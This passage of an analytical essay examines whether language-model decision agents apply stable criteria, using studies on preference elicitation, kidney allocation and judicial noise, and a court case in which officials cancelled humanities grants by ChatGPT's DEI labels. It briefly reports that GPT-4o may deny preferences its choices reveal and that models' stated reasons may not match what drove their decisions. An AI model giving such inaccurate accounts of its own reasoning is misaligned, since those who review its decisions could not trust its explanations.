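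Both studies tested GPT-4o, and their results conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues also tested changes of format by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions and replacing "A" and "B" with other labels. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, scores remained highly correlated across these changes. But a correlation is unaffected by a change that moves all the scores by the same amount. If reversing the list of answers added 0.2 to every rating, the correlation would still be perfect, while comparing average ratings, as Khan and colleagues did, would show a shift of 0.2.

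If all of an agent's scores shift by the same amount, the number that pass a fixed cutoff may change, but their ranking stays the same. Such a shift could turn many housing benefit grants into refusals without affecting who gets a vacant flat. An agent could therefore have a determinate criterion for allocating the flat but not for deciding the benefit claims.

### Adding a neutral answer

The two groups disagree most directly about how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from its forced choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in 100 percent of the comparisons. They conclude that such preferences come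 largely from the question format.

That conclusion may go too far, because somebody with a slight leaning could sensibly choose the midpoint when it is available and follow the leaning when it is not. Even a ratio of ten to one can come from a slight leaning, because of how it was calculated. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve for each country, U = a·ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). Suppose a is 0.1 and the combined standard deviation of the two utilities is 1. A difference of 0.23 between the two b values then gives a rate of ten to one, but the model would choose the favoured country only 59 percent of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. A large ratio can therefore mean that the model barely responds to the number of lives, rather than that it strongly prefers one nationality.

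The neutral answers are ambiguous too. GPT-4o might be indifferent, or it might have learned in training to call all lives equal whenever the question allows it. Offering the midpoint in a choice between ten lives in one country and one life in another would help separate these explanations, since a model that values all lives equally should save the ten.

The council should give the agent the same options an official would have. If officials can refer a doubtful claim to a panel but the agent can only grant or refuse it, the agent's decisions will seem to reflect priorities when they may only be forced guesses.

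### Who gets the kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to the council's in *Who Gets the Kidney?*. They gave nine models pairs of patients who both needed the one available kidney. One experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption or number of dependants, and each model answered the whole set 60 times at temperature 1. For most pairs, a model chose the same patient in nearly all 60 runs.

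Dickerson and colleagues then described Patient B before Patient A. According to the published fractions, this changed the preferred patient in 16 of the 126 combinations of model and patient pair. Two Gemini models changed none of their 14 choices, and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed five. Asking about the pairs in a different order changed 13 choices, including six by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A second experiment looked for the models' priorities by combining two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems and skin cancer in remission). This gave eight patients and 28 pairs, and 30 copies of each model judged every pair. Some models came close to following a one-sentence rule. DeepSeek-R1's was to favour the younger patient, then the lighter drinker if the ages were equal, then the healthier one if drinking was also equal.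 The table shows the share of comparisons each patient would win under a strict version of this rule and the share each won in the experiment.

| Patient | Strict rule | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, light drinker, healthy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Young, light drinker, past cancer | 86% | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| Young, heavy drinker, healthy | 71% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
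| Young, heavy drinker, past cancer | 57% | 53% | 53% | 51% |
| Old, light drinker, healthy | 43% | 46% | 47% | 49% |
| Old, light drinker, past cancer | 29% | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| Old, heavy drinker, healthy | 14% | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| Old, heavy drinker, past cancer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3.3 70B was about as consistent but prioritized drinking over age, so it ranked a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank above a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily. Both models had a fairly determinate criterion, and a patient's chances could depend on which model the hospital used.

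Swapping the patients or reordering the questions produced no clear change in these priorities. This is probably the clearest example of models whose individual decisions are unstable while their criterion is fairly stable. However, the two results concern different facts about the patients. All 16 choices that changed after the swap involved patients with different numbers of dependants. Only seven of the 14 pairs differed in that way, so the swap changed a quarter of the choices in those seven pairs. The second experiment, which found the stable priorities, left dependants out. The models may have had a settled view about age and alcohol but not about dependants.

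A criterion can thus be determinate for some facts and not for others, and a reviewer could test each fact separately. If the council's agent treated long absences consistently but was inconsistent about whether caring for a relative counts in the claimant's favour, a refusal based on the length of an absence would be easier to defend than one based on its purpose.

The stable priorities also depended on each model seeing its earlier questions and answers. When Dickerson and colleagues removed this history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. When a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker in the same health, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped ranking the two factors and chose whoever was called Patient A. A model that can read its previous answers may stay consistent by following them, as an official follows precedent.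 A benefits agent would normally handle each file without seeing earlier ones, so the results without history better indicate what it would do.

### Changes of temperature and task

The labels of two of the 14 kidney choices, numbers 6 and 9, were probably swapped by mistake between experiments. In one of these pairs, one patient had one drink a day and the other had two. GPT-4o always chose the lighter drinker at temperature 1 and always chose the heavier drinker at temperatures 0 and 2. Its choices reversed similarly for the other pair, who differed by one dependant, and five other models showed the same pattern. A swap would explain these reversals. Temperature alone is an unlikely cause, because raising it should make choices more random, not reverse them and then reverse them back.

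In most models, the priorities over age, drinking and health were less sensitive to temperature. But Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients clearly only at temperatures 0 and 1. At temperature 2, every patient won between 46 and 53 percent of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro narrowly put age before drinking at the default temperature and reversed the order at temperature 2.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, found more stability in three psychological tests. In one, the player draws cards from four decks and learns which decks pay best over time. In another, the player bets on whether a coin is under a red or a blue box, knowing how many boxes there are of each colour. In the third, the player matches cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice. The researchers repeated each test with GPT-4o under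 15 to 19 variations, including lower temperatures, rescaled scores, and economic or medical settings, and report that its decision patterns remained "qualitatively unchanged".

These tests reward good play, which gives a model that understands the task a reason to converge on the same pattern. The council's agent gets no corrective score after each claim. The robustness check also covered only one of the study's five models, GPT-4o, with ten repetitions per variation. Some variations told it to play as a cautious person or a risk-taker, which arguably should have changed its pattern. If an agent's pattern stays the same after an instruction to be more cautious, a council may be unable to correct its agent by rewriting the prompt.

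### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Where a case has a right answer, it is possible to measure how far an agent's mistakes come from a consistently wrong criterion and how far from inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the formula

error = bias² + variance

where bias is the distance between the agent's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the law requires the council to grant the claim, with a grant again counted as 1 and a refusal as 0. Under wording A the squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.24, so variance makes up 60 percent of the total error of 0.40. Under wording B the squared bias is 0.36 and the variance is still 0.24, so its share is 40 percent.

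These shares equal the grant rates because an agent that gives the right answer with probability p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the variance share is always p. An agent that wrongly refuses a claim once in 100 runs has a variance share of 99 percent, and one that always refuses it has a share of zero. An agent with a high share may therefore still have a criterion, and may even be applying the right one with occasional slips, while an agent with a low share may be reliably applying a wrong one.

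Hägele and colleagues used more general versions of the formula and took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. The variance share was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so they compared long and short runs on the same question. The long runs still had a clearly higher variance share, although they were about as accurate. On the multiple-choice tests, each sample also used different worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes some effects of changing the prompt as well as random sampling.

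The researchers also tested agents that used tools to fix faults in real software, and recorded which automatic tests each repaired program passed. Runs with more actions than usual for a task again had a higher variance share. A benefits agent that searched tenancy records and chose which documents to open could diverge similarly between runs, since a run that never opened the mother's hospital letter would base its decision on different evidence.

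Larger models were not always more consistent. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. That share can rise even when variance falls, if bias falls faster. These results still fit the low rate of preference cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found in large models, because most of their comparisons were probably easy.

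The method doesn't work where the law allows either outcome, because bias can only be defined relative to a right answer. Hägele and colleagues had this problem with open-ended questions about AI safety, so for those they measured only how much the content of the answers varied. The council could do the same for a claim where "temporary" could fairly be read either way.

### What models say they prioritise

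Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. The answers in *Utility Engineering* are closer to stated preferences, because the choices were hypothetical. But a ranking inferred from thousands of specific answers can differ from the model's general description of its priorities. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright, even though its forced choices imply unequal values.

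They also tested whether the fitted scores predicted answers in the model's own words, using questions such as which painting from a Boston museum it would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option just over 60 percent of the time. The test is strict, since naming the second-best painting counts as a failure. Still, in more than a third of cases the ranking failed to predict what the model said it would do, and a model that actually had to carry out a painting might not choose the one it had named.

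A general statement can be true and still be a poor guide to decisions. When allocating a kidney at temperature 1, GPT-4o always chose a patient with two dependants over an otherwise identical patient with one, so it would be accurate if it said that dependants count in a patient's favour. But it also always chose an 18-year-old with no dependants over a 32-year-old with two. The older patient would need to know how much dependants count, which the statement leaves out.

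The council could check its agent's refusal letters in this way by independently varying the length of the absence, its purpose and the claimant's plans to return across several hundred files. It could then compare each fact's effect on the grant rate with the reasons given in the letters. If most letters cited the length of the absence but length hardly affected the grant rate, a court would have good grounds to distrust the letters.

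The test would have to use the prompt that the council uses for real claims. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, its scores as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its scores as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its scores as Donald Trump. A single sentence naming the politician made the difference, so priorities measured under one prompt may not hold for the same model under another.

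## How much human decision-makers vary

The housing claimant's complaint is that a single decision-maker both grants and refuses the same claim. The council would probably reply that human officials are inconsistent too. Court records and experiments support this reply, but they mostly show different officials deciding similar cases differently, rather than one official deciding the same case both ways.

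### Differences between officials

US asylum cases are a good test of how much decision-makers vary because clerks assign them at random, so officials in the same office should receive similar mixes of strong and weak claims. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. In one regional office, officers' acceptance rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68 percent.

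The two Miami judges' grant rates differ by 83 percentage points, so if they had decided the same cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83 percent of them. A small gap would not have shown that they agreed, since two judges who each grant half of all claims could be granting opposite halves.

The gaps between judges have persisted. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by a research group that collects immigration court records, gives rates from 4.8 to 97.1 percent for judges in San Francisco. In 2007, TRAC had found denial rates from 9.5 to 91.6 percent in New York. These figures combine applicants of all nationalities, with and without lawyers, so they are weaker evidence than the Colombian comparison.

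A noise audit avoids unequal caseloads by giving the same files to many professionals. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein 2021) describes one at an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10 percent. The median difference was 55 percent of the two prices' average, which is the gap when one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another quotes $16,700.

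The book also reanalyses a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 invented cases. The judges' decisions on whether to impose prison were unanimous in only three cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. The standard deviation between judges on the same case was 3.4 years, which the book splits into two parts of about 2.4 years each (3.4² is roughly 2.4² + 2.4²). The first part reflects how harsh each judge was overall, and the second reflects how judges responded to particular cases, as when a generally lenient judge is hard on fraud. Because each judge saw each case only once, the second part also includes any effect of the judge's mood that day.

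So the council's reply is partly right, since an office where 60 of 100 officials would always grant the claim gives the claimant the same chance as the agent does. But if an official in that office refused her because he always applied a ten-week limit, she could challenge the limit, whereas the agent may have no such limit for her to find.

### Variation within one official

Measuring how much a single judge varies is harder than comparing different judges, because a judge who sees a case again will probably remember it. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that even giving different judges the same file "has proven impractical", partly because the suggestion of inconsistency tends to offend them. It instead compares models, each trained on one judge's past decisions. The noise audits show, however, that some judges do agree to decide the same cases.

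The best-known evidence that the same judge's decisions vary comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65 percent.

Danziger and colleagues found that the share of prisoners who succeeded before parole boards fell from 65 percent to almost nothing before each break. This suggests that hungry or tired judges refuse more often, but only if the order of cases was unrelated to their strength. *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) reports that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners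 succeeded about 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they took lawyers into account, and a difference of 20 points is too small to explain a fall that large.

Scheduling may explain much of the rest. Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, notes that favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break, the cases heard at the end of a session will mostly be quick refusals. His simulations produced a downward trend in favourable rulings without any hunger or fatigue. The parole study is therefore poor evidence that a judge would decide the same case differently before and after lunch.

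Another study cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) avoids this problem. Eren and Mocan, in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, found that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences in the week after a prominent local college football team unexpectedly lost. The effect came from judges who had studied at that college. A football result doesn't change which cases come before the court, so this is better evidence that an irrelevant event can affect a judge. The study shows only an average shift, not how often one judge would change a decision.

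Repeat tests work better with material that people forget, and an examiner is more likely to forget a pair of fingerprints than an official is to forget a tenant who spent eleven weeks nursing her mother. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on some of the same pairs of prints after about seven months. The examiners repeated about nine in ten of their earlier conclusions that two prints did or did not come from the same finger.

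Court records can show how a judge changes over several years, but that is a different kind of variation. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) follows 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and the rise averaged 33 percentage points. Changes in policy or in the cases they received could explain some of this. So nobody knows whether a typical official would be more or less consistent than the council's agent on a file as close as the claimant's.

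### Language models in the judges' place

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment used four versions of an appeal in an international war crimes case, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken the same test resembled the model. According to Tech.co's *Study*, GPT followed the law in more than 90 percent of its decisions and the students in 85 percent of theirs.

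If sympathy was legally irrelevant, GPT-4o behaved as a decision-maker with a determinate criterion should. But 31 judges spread over four versions is a small sample, and comparing groups of judges can't show whether any one judge would have decided differently. The result is consistent with GPT-4o's instability on split appeals, because here the experimenters had made precedent point one way.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy, but neither worked. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, suggests that the model's formalism is "deeply embedded" in its architecture, but a few failed prompts are not enough evidence for that claim.

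A follow-up experiment tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on which state's law should govern a claim over a car accident. The models applied the rules without a mistake, while human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and made some factual and legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner. However, the experiment counted every departure from the expected outcome as an error, even under a flexible standard that leaves judges some discretion.

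*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering about 50,000 decisions by three models, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models varied far less than the people did. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. Unlike in Posner and Saran's experiment, the models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would decide. A council may therefore influence its agent's criterion more with one line of the prompt than it could influence its staff's with a memo.

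Decisions that vary little can still be inaccurate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), 123 retired judges and three models sentenced the defendants in the same two invented cases. The models' sentences varied less and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study uses that average as a cautious benchmark for the right sentence. But any decision-maker that stays near the average will do well by this measure, even if most of the judges are too harsh.

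*Generative Gap Filling* argues that critics overstate how unstable models are. Part of its evidence is that models are about as far from the average human answer as individual people are. On disputed word meanings, such as whether a taco is a sandwich, the typical respondent was 21 to 23 points from that average, GPT-4.1 was 19.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9. This comparison uses differences between people, so it doesn't show whether one person would change an answer as often as the model does.

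### Less noise, but a similar bias

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, made it possible to compare directly how an irrelevant change affects people and models. In an earlier study, 120 Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople had read six simplified criminal cases, with the evidence against the defendant either before or after the evidence in his favour, and rated his guilt from 1 to 10. Bessis and colleagues gave the same cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, with 720 trials per model.

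| Who rated | Average guilt, evidence against him first | Average guilt, evidence against him last | Spread on the same case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 4.3 | 5.6 | about 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 5.4 | about 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | about 0.7 |

The averages pool trials with and without a preliminary rating. The last column gives standard deviations calculated from the published statistics, and the estimate for people is rougher. For each model, the figure measures variation across repeated trials, while the human figure combines differences between people with variation within each person.

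The order of the evidence shifted GPT-4o's ratings slightly more than people's, even though GPT-4o's ratings varied much less. If a defendant were rated once in each order, the rating with the damaging evidence last would be higher about 85 percent of the time with GPT-4o and about 65 percent of the time with two randomly chosen people. GPT-5.2 would be close to the human figure, because its order effect and its spread are both smaller. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the order effect by about a fifth, but none of the prompts removed it.

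Asking GPT-4o for a preliminary rating after the first half of the evidence raised its final rating by about one point, whichever half came first. In people, the same request instead strengthened the influence of the later evidence. An authority that added a preliminary assessment as a safeguard could therefore unintentionally make such a model harsher.

### Where the human and the model still differ

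Anyone with access to a model can rerun it, which makes its decisions easier to review legally than a person's. A claimant could use the council's 200 runs to show that the order of two sentences mattered, and a council with a consistent agent could use reruns in its defence. Tests on models can also reveal discrimination. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* reports that, across 3,236 outputs, six models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. Nobody can run the same test on a judge who has already decided a case. But the model loses this advantage if the authority hasn't kept the model, the settings and the exact input.

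Human officials have an advantage over an agent when a mistake could spread across many claims. If a council's 20 officials handle equal shares of its claims and one wrongly applies a ten-week limit, the mistake can affect 5 percent of them. If an agent decides every claim by that limit, the mistake can affect them all, and an appeal to another copy of the same agent may repeat it. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found that models' judgments of reasonable conduct varied less than people's and tended to favour the government and corporations. Favouring the government would be especially harmful in benefit claims, where the claimant's opponent is a public body. But a repeated mistake is easier to detect than one official's habit, and the council may be able to correct it for everyone by changing the prompt or the model.

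People also have the advantage that others can question them and hold them to their earlier reasons. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because courts often restrict questions about an official's private thinking. Katz and Zamir note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any. Posner doubts that a model's stated reasons are what motivated its decision, but he also sees a gap between how judges publicly justify their decisions and how they reach them. He still wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" in close cases.

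An official who wrote last month that a twelve-week absence was temporary would have to explain why eleven weeks is too long today. The agent normally has no record of last month's letter. The council could add past decisions to the agent's prompt, and the models in the kidney experiment ranked patients more consistently when they could see their earlier answers. But Katz and Zamir found in 2026 experiments that giving models precedents, or requiring them to state reasons, had little effect on their decisions, so the council would have to test whether its agent followed the past decisions in its prompt.

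## How courts have treated model-made decisions and varying answers

Courts have rarely had to identify the reason for a decision that a language model helped make. The fullest example is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which a federal trial court in New York decided on 7 May 2026. The judge found one clear reason behind more than a thousand cancelled grants, although many of the model's answers made no sense. A few other judges have asked a model the same question several times, and they disagree about how to interpret the differences between its answers.

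### The cancelled grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds research, books, archives and exhibitions. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh chose which grants to cancel. Both were officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January. McMahon writes in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that neither had any experience in government, grant administration or judging humanities projects.

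The president had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated the grants for their connection with it. Fox looked for more DEI-related grants among those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short project descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to be fewer than 120 characters and begin with "Yes." or "No.", followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither official read the grant applications.

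Some of ChatGPT's answers are hard to connect with any meaning of DEI. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes, but its explanation only summarised the project and added "#DEI". It also answered yes for a scholarly edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome. Its explanation was that the edition would help people understand Roman history and law. It answered yes for a whaling museum's exhibition, apparently because the museum had described it as "inclusive".

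Fox pasted these answers into the lists of grants to cancel. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the officials labelled as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone, about three quarters of the total. The lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, so 1,057 is not the number of grants for which ChatGPT's answer was yes. The officials cancelled most of the remaining grants because the Biden administration had awarded them.

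### Where the judge found the reason

The cancellation letters were of little use as evidence of why the grants were cancelled. In one version, DOGE staff wrote that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that it failed to comply with its terms, and that the agency was redirecting its money to the president's agenda. They did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The government's first version of the official record consisted of 27 documents, none of which showed how anyone had selected the grants. McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to question the officials. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence that ChatGPT had played a part. The housing claimant has only her refusal letter, so she would need a court to order the same kind of disclosure and questioning in her case.

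The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classifications that depended on a project's viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had "defined the operative viewpoint-based criterion" by picking the tool and writing the prompt, and the officials had then adopted the answers. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

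This reasoning doesn't depend on why ChatGPT answered as it did. ChatGPT first helped to label the grants, and the officials then cancelled the ones with the label. The officials followed a simple, determinate rule, since Cavanaugh agreed in his testimony that a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list. Nobody established what rule, if any, ChatGPT followed when it answered yes for the plastics history.

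An email from the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, supports her finding. He told Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the explanation in the spreadsheet made clear that it had no DEI component. The officials rejected his recommendation and cancelled grants for projects that had the label but no real connection with DEI, which suggests that they were acting on the label.

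However, the label made little difference under the stricter test of whether the outcome would have changed without it. The officials put about 1,477 grants on their cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. If 1,057 of the cancelled grants had the DEI label, roughly 420 did not, so a grant without the label still had about a nine in ten chance of cancellation. In American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the plaintiffs likewise say that the officials first selected more than 1,000 grants as DEI, then added the remaining Biden-era grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

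The plastics historian would therefore probably have lost the grant whatever ChatGPT answered. This did not affect McMahon's ruling, because she held that the fallback reason, association with the previous administration, was also unconstitutional. If the fallback had been lawful, she would have had to decide whether it could save the cancellations, which is a question of mixed-motive law. She identified the reason the officials acted on, which is not always the one that determined the result.

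### Why incoherent answers did not matter

The First Amendment forbids the US government to take away a benefit because it dislikes the recipient's viewpoint. The official's motive determines whether there is a violation, even if the official is wrong about the viewpoint. McMahon relies on *Heffernan v. City of Paterson*, a 2016 Supreme Court case about a police officer whose superiors demoted him because they mistakenly believed he was campaigning for a mayoral candidate. Removing the grants therefore violated the First Amendment whether or not DOGE's classifications were coherent, because the officials had set out to remove grants that they perceived as expressing ideas they disfavoured.

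The same reasoning allowed the grant holders to sue as a group. The government objected that the court would have to examine each grant to see whether it really involved DEI. McMahon answered that the label's accuracy had never mattered to the officials, and that the injury came from "a common process and a common criterion".

Inconsistent answers therefore wouldn't have mattered either. Suppose ChatGPT would have said yes to the Roman laws in six runs out of ten. The officials would still have cancelled the grant because of its label, and the label would still have been an unlawful reason even if it had come up by chance. The plaintiffs could win without rerunning the descriptions. The judgment mentions no rerun by either side, although the spreadsheet had more than 1,100 rows and repeating the exercise would have been easy.

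Reruns could have strengthened another part of the case. McMahon concludes that ChatGPT's classifications depended on ethnicity by comparing two projects about veterans. ChatGPT returned "yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. The other project offered discussions of war literature to veterans and serving soldiers and, in separate forums, to residents of West Texas. ChatGPT returned "no" for that one, with the explanation that the project focused on veterans.

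That may well be right, but one answer per description is weak evidence for it. The descriptions differed in other ways, and either answer might have changed on another run. A direct test would replace "Chinese American" with "West Texan" in the first description and run both versions many times. A large fall in the share of yes answers would show that ethnicity affected the label.

McMahon is also too confident in saying that hundreds of the explanations make clear that ChatGPT classified a grant as DEI solely because of a race, a sex or another protected trait. Fox's prompt required the yes or no to come first, so unless the version he used reasoned before replying, the explanation was written after the answer and cannot have influenced it. She suggests elsewhere that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied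 them. That would require the requests to have shared a conversation or some other memory, because a model can't react to requests that aren't in its input. The words "at all" in the prompt are a simpler explanation for many of the yes answers.

Her conclusion about the government holds despite these doubts because Fox, an official, testified to his own reason for agreeing with ChatGPT, whatever the basis for ChatGPT's label. One of the cancelled grants was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white militia killed Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873. ChatGPT had labelled the documentary DEI because the event affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed with the label, and when the plaintiffs' lawyer asked him why, he said, "It's focused on a singular race."

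### Three grounds, and one claim left undecided

The court declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment by targeting viewpoints associated with DEI and by penalising association with the Biden administration. They violated the equal protection guarantee that courts read into the Fifth Amendment, because the officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. And DOGE had no statutory authority to cancel the grants.

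Congress gave the NEH's chairperson, not DOGE, control of the grants, so DOGE lacked authority regardless of how well ChatGPT works. Fox and Cavanaugh would have lacked authority to decide even if they had read every application carefully and applied a sensible standard consistently.

McMahon did not decide whether the use of ChatGPT was arbitrary and capricious. Courts apply that test under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute they usually use to review US federal agencies, and it would have made the incoherent answers much harder to disregard. The plaintiffs had raised the claim, and at an earlier stage she thought it likely to succeed so far as it rested on the First Amendment violation. But two Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 cast doubt on whether trial courts may hear such claims about cancelled grants. One group of plaintiffs conceded that the orders appeared to rule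 out its claim, but preserved the point for appeal. The plaintiffs' brief argued only the three grounds on which they won, and McMahon left the arbitrary-and-capricious claim undecided because it would have brought them no further relief.

She did consider rationality, but in the sense of whether the criterion was connected to the government's aims. The government said that the cancellations served aims such as rewarding merit and reducing waste, and she answered that the race or sex of the people a project studies has no bearing on either. The cancellations would therefore have failed even the most lenient form of equal protection review. Her objection would apply equally to a model that picked out every project about Black history without a mistake, so the ruling offers little direct support for the argument that inconsistent answers make a decision unlawful.

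### If the prompt had contained a lawful test

A court doesn't need to ask how well officials applied a forbidden criterion, but when the criterion is lawful, its application may be the only thing left to challenge.

McMahon illustrates what the government may lawfully do with *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), in which the Supreme Court allowed Congress to deny a tax advantage to organisations that do substantial lobbying. If Congress had also barred the NEH from funding lobbying, the agency's chairperson might have asked ChatGPT whether each project was related to lobbying. ChatGPT might have answered yes for the plastics history, which describes an industry lobbying city governments, although studying lobbying is different from doing it. The chairperson would have had the authority to decide, and the prompt would have contained a lawful criterion. But a court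 would still have needed to know why the model answered yes, and perhaps whether it would do so again, and could not have learned either from the prompt.

The housing agent raises the same problem, since its prompt repeats the law on temporary absences. Under the reasoning in the NEH case, the refusal is the council's own act, and the council cannot blame the model. The claimant therefore knows whom to sue, but she still doesn't know why the council refused a claim that its agent grants in 60 runs out of 100.

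DOGE adopted ChatGPT's explanations, and McMahon used that adoption to hold officials responsible for reasons they had not checked. The council might argue that it likewise adopts the reason in each letter. But letting an authority that checks nothing rely on a reason that happens to be lawful would go much further than McMahon did. The council could then defend the refusal by citing the sentence about eleven weeks, without anyone considering the 60 grants on the same file.

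The judgment should also worry officials who sign letters written by an agent. McDonald testified that he had been the final decision-maker, but he couldn't explain why the officials had kept some grants and cancelled others that looked similar. McMahon took this as a sign that McDonald had exercised no real authority. A court could draw the same inference about a council officer who signs a refusal and can't explain why the agent approves the same file on another run. Pesch proposes that an official who checks and signs a draft adopts its reasons. That proposal therefore works only if the official could defend the decision without the draft.

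The order allows the NEH to act against particular grants on "lawful and individualized grounds". The judgment does not bind other judges because it is a trial court's decision.

### Judges who repeated the question

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, the judge saw for himself that a model's answers can vary. A beneficiary complained that the trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas for too long. The beneficiary's expert calculated what the money would have earned elsewhere and used Microsoft's Copilot to check his figures. He couldn't remember what he had typed, and he couldn't say which sources Copilot had used or how it had reached its result.

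The judge asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have become by January 2021. One court computer returned $949,070.97, a second returned $948,209.63, and a third returned slightly more than $951,000. The judge acknowledged that the differences were small, but thought that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that a court should hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

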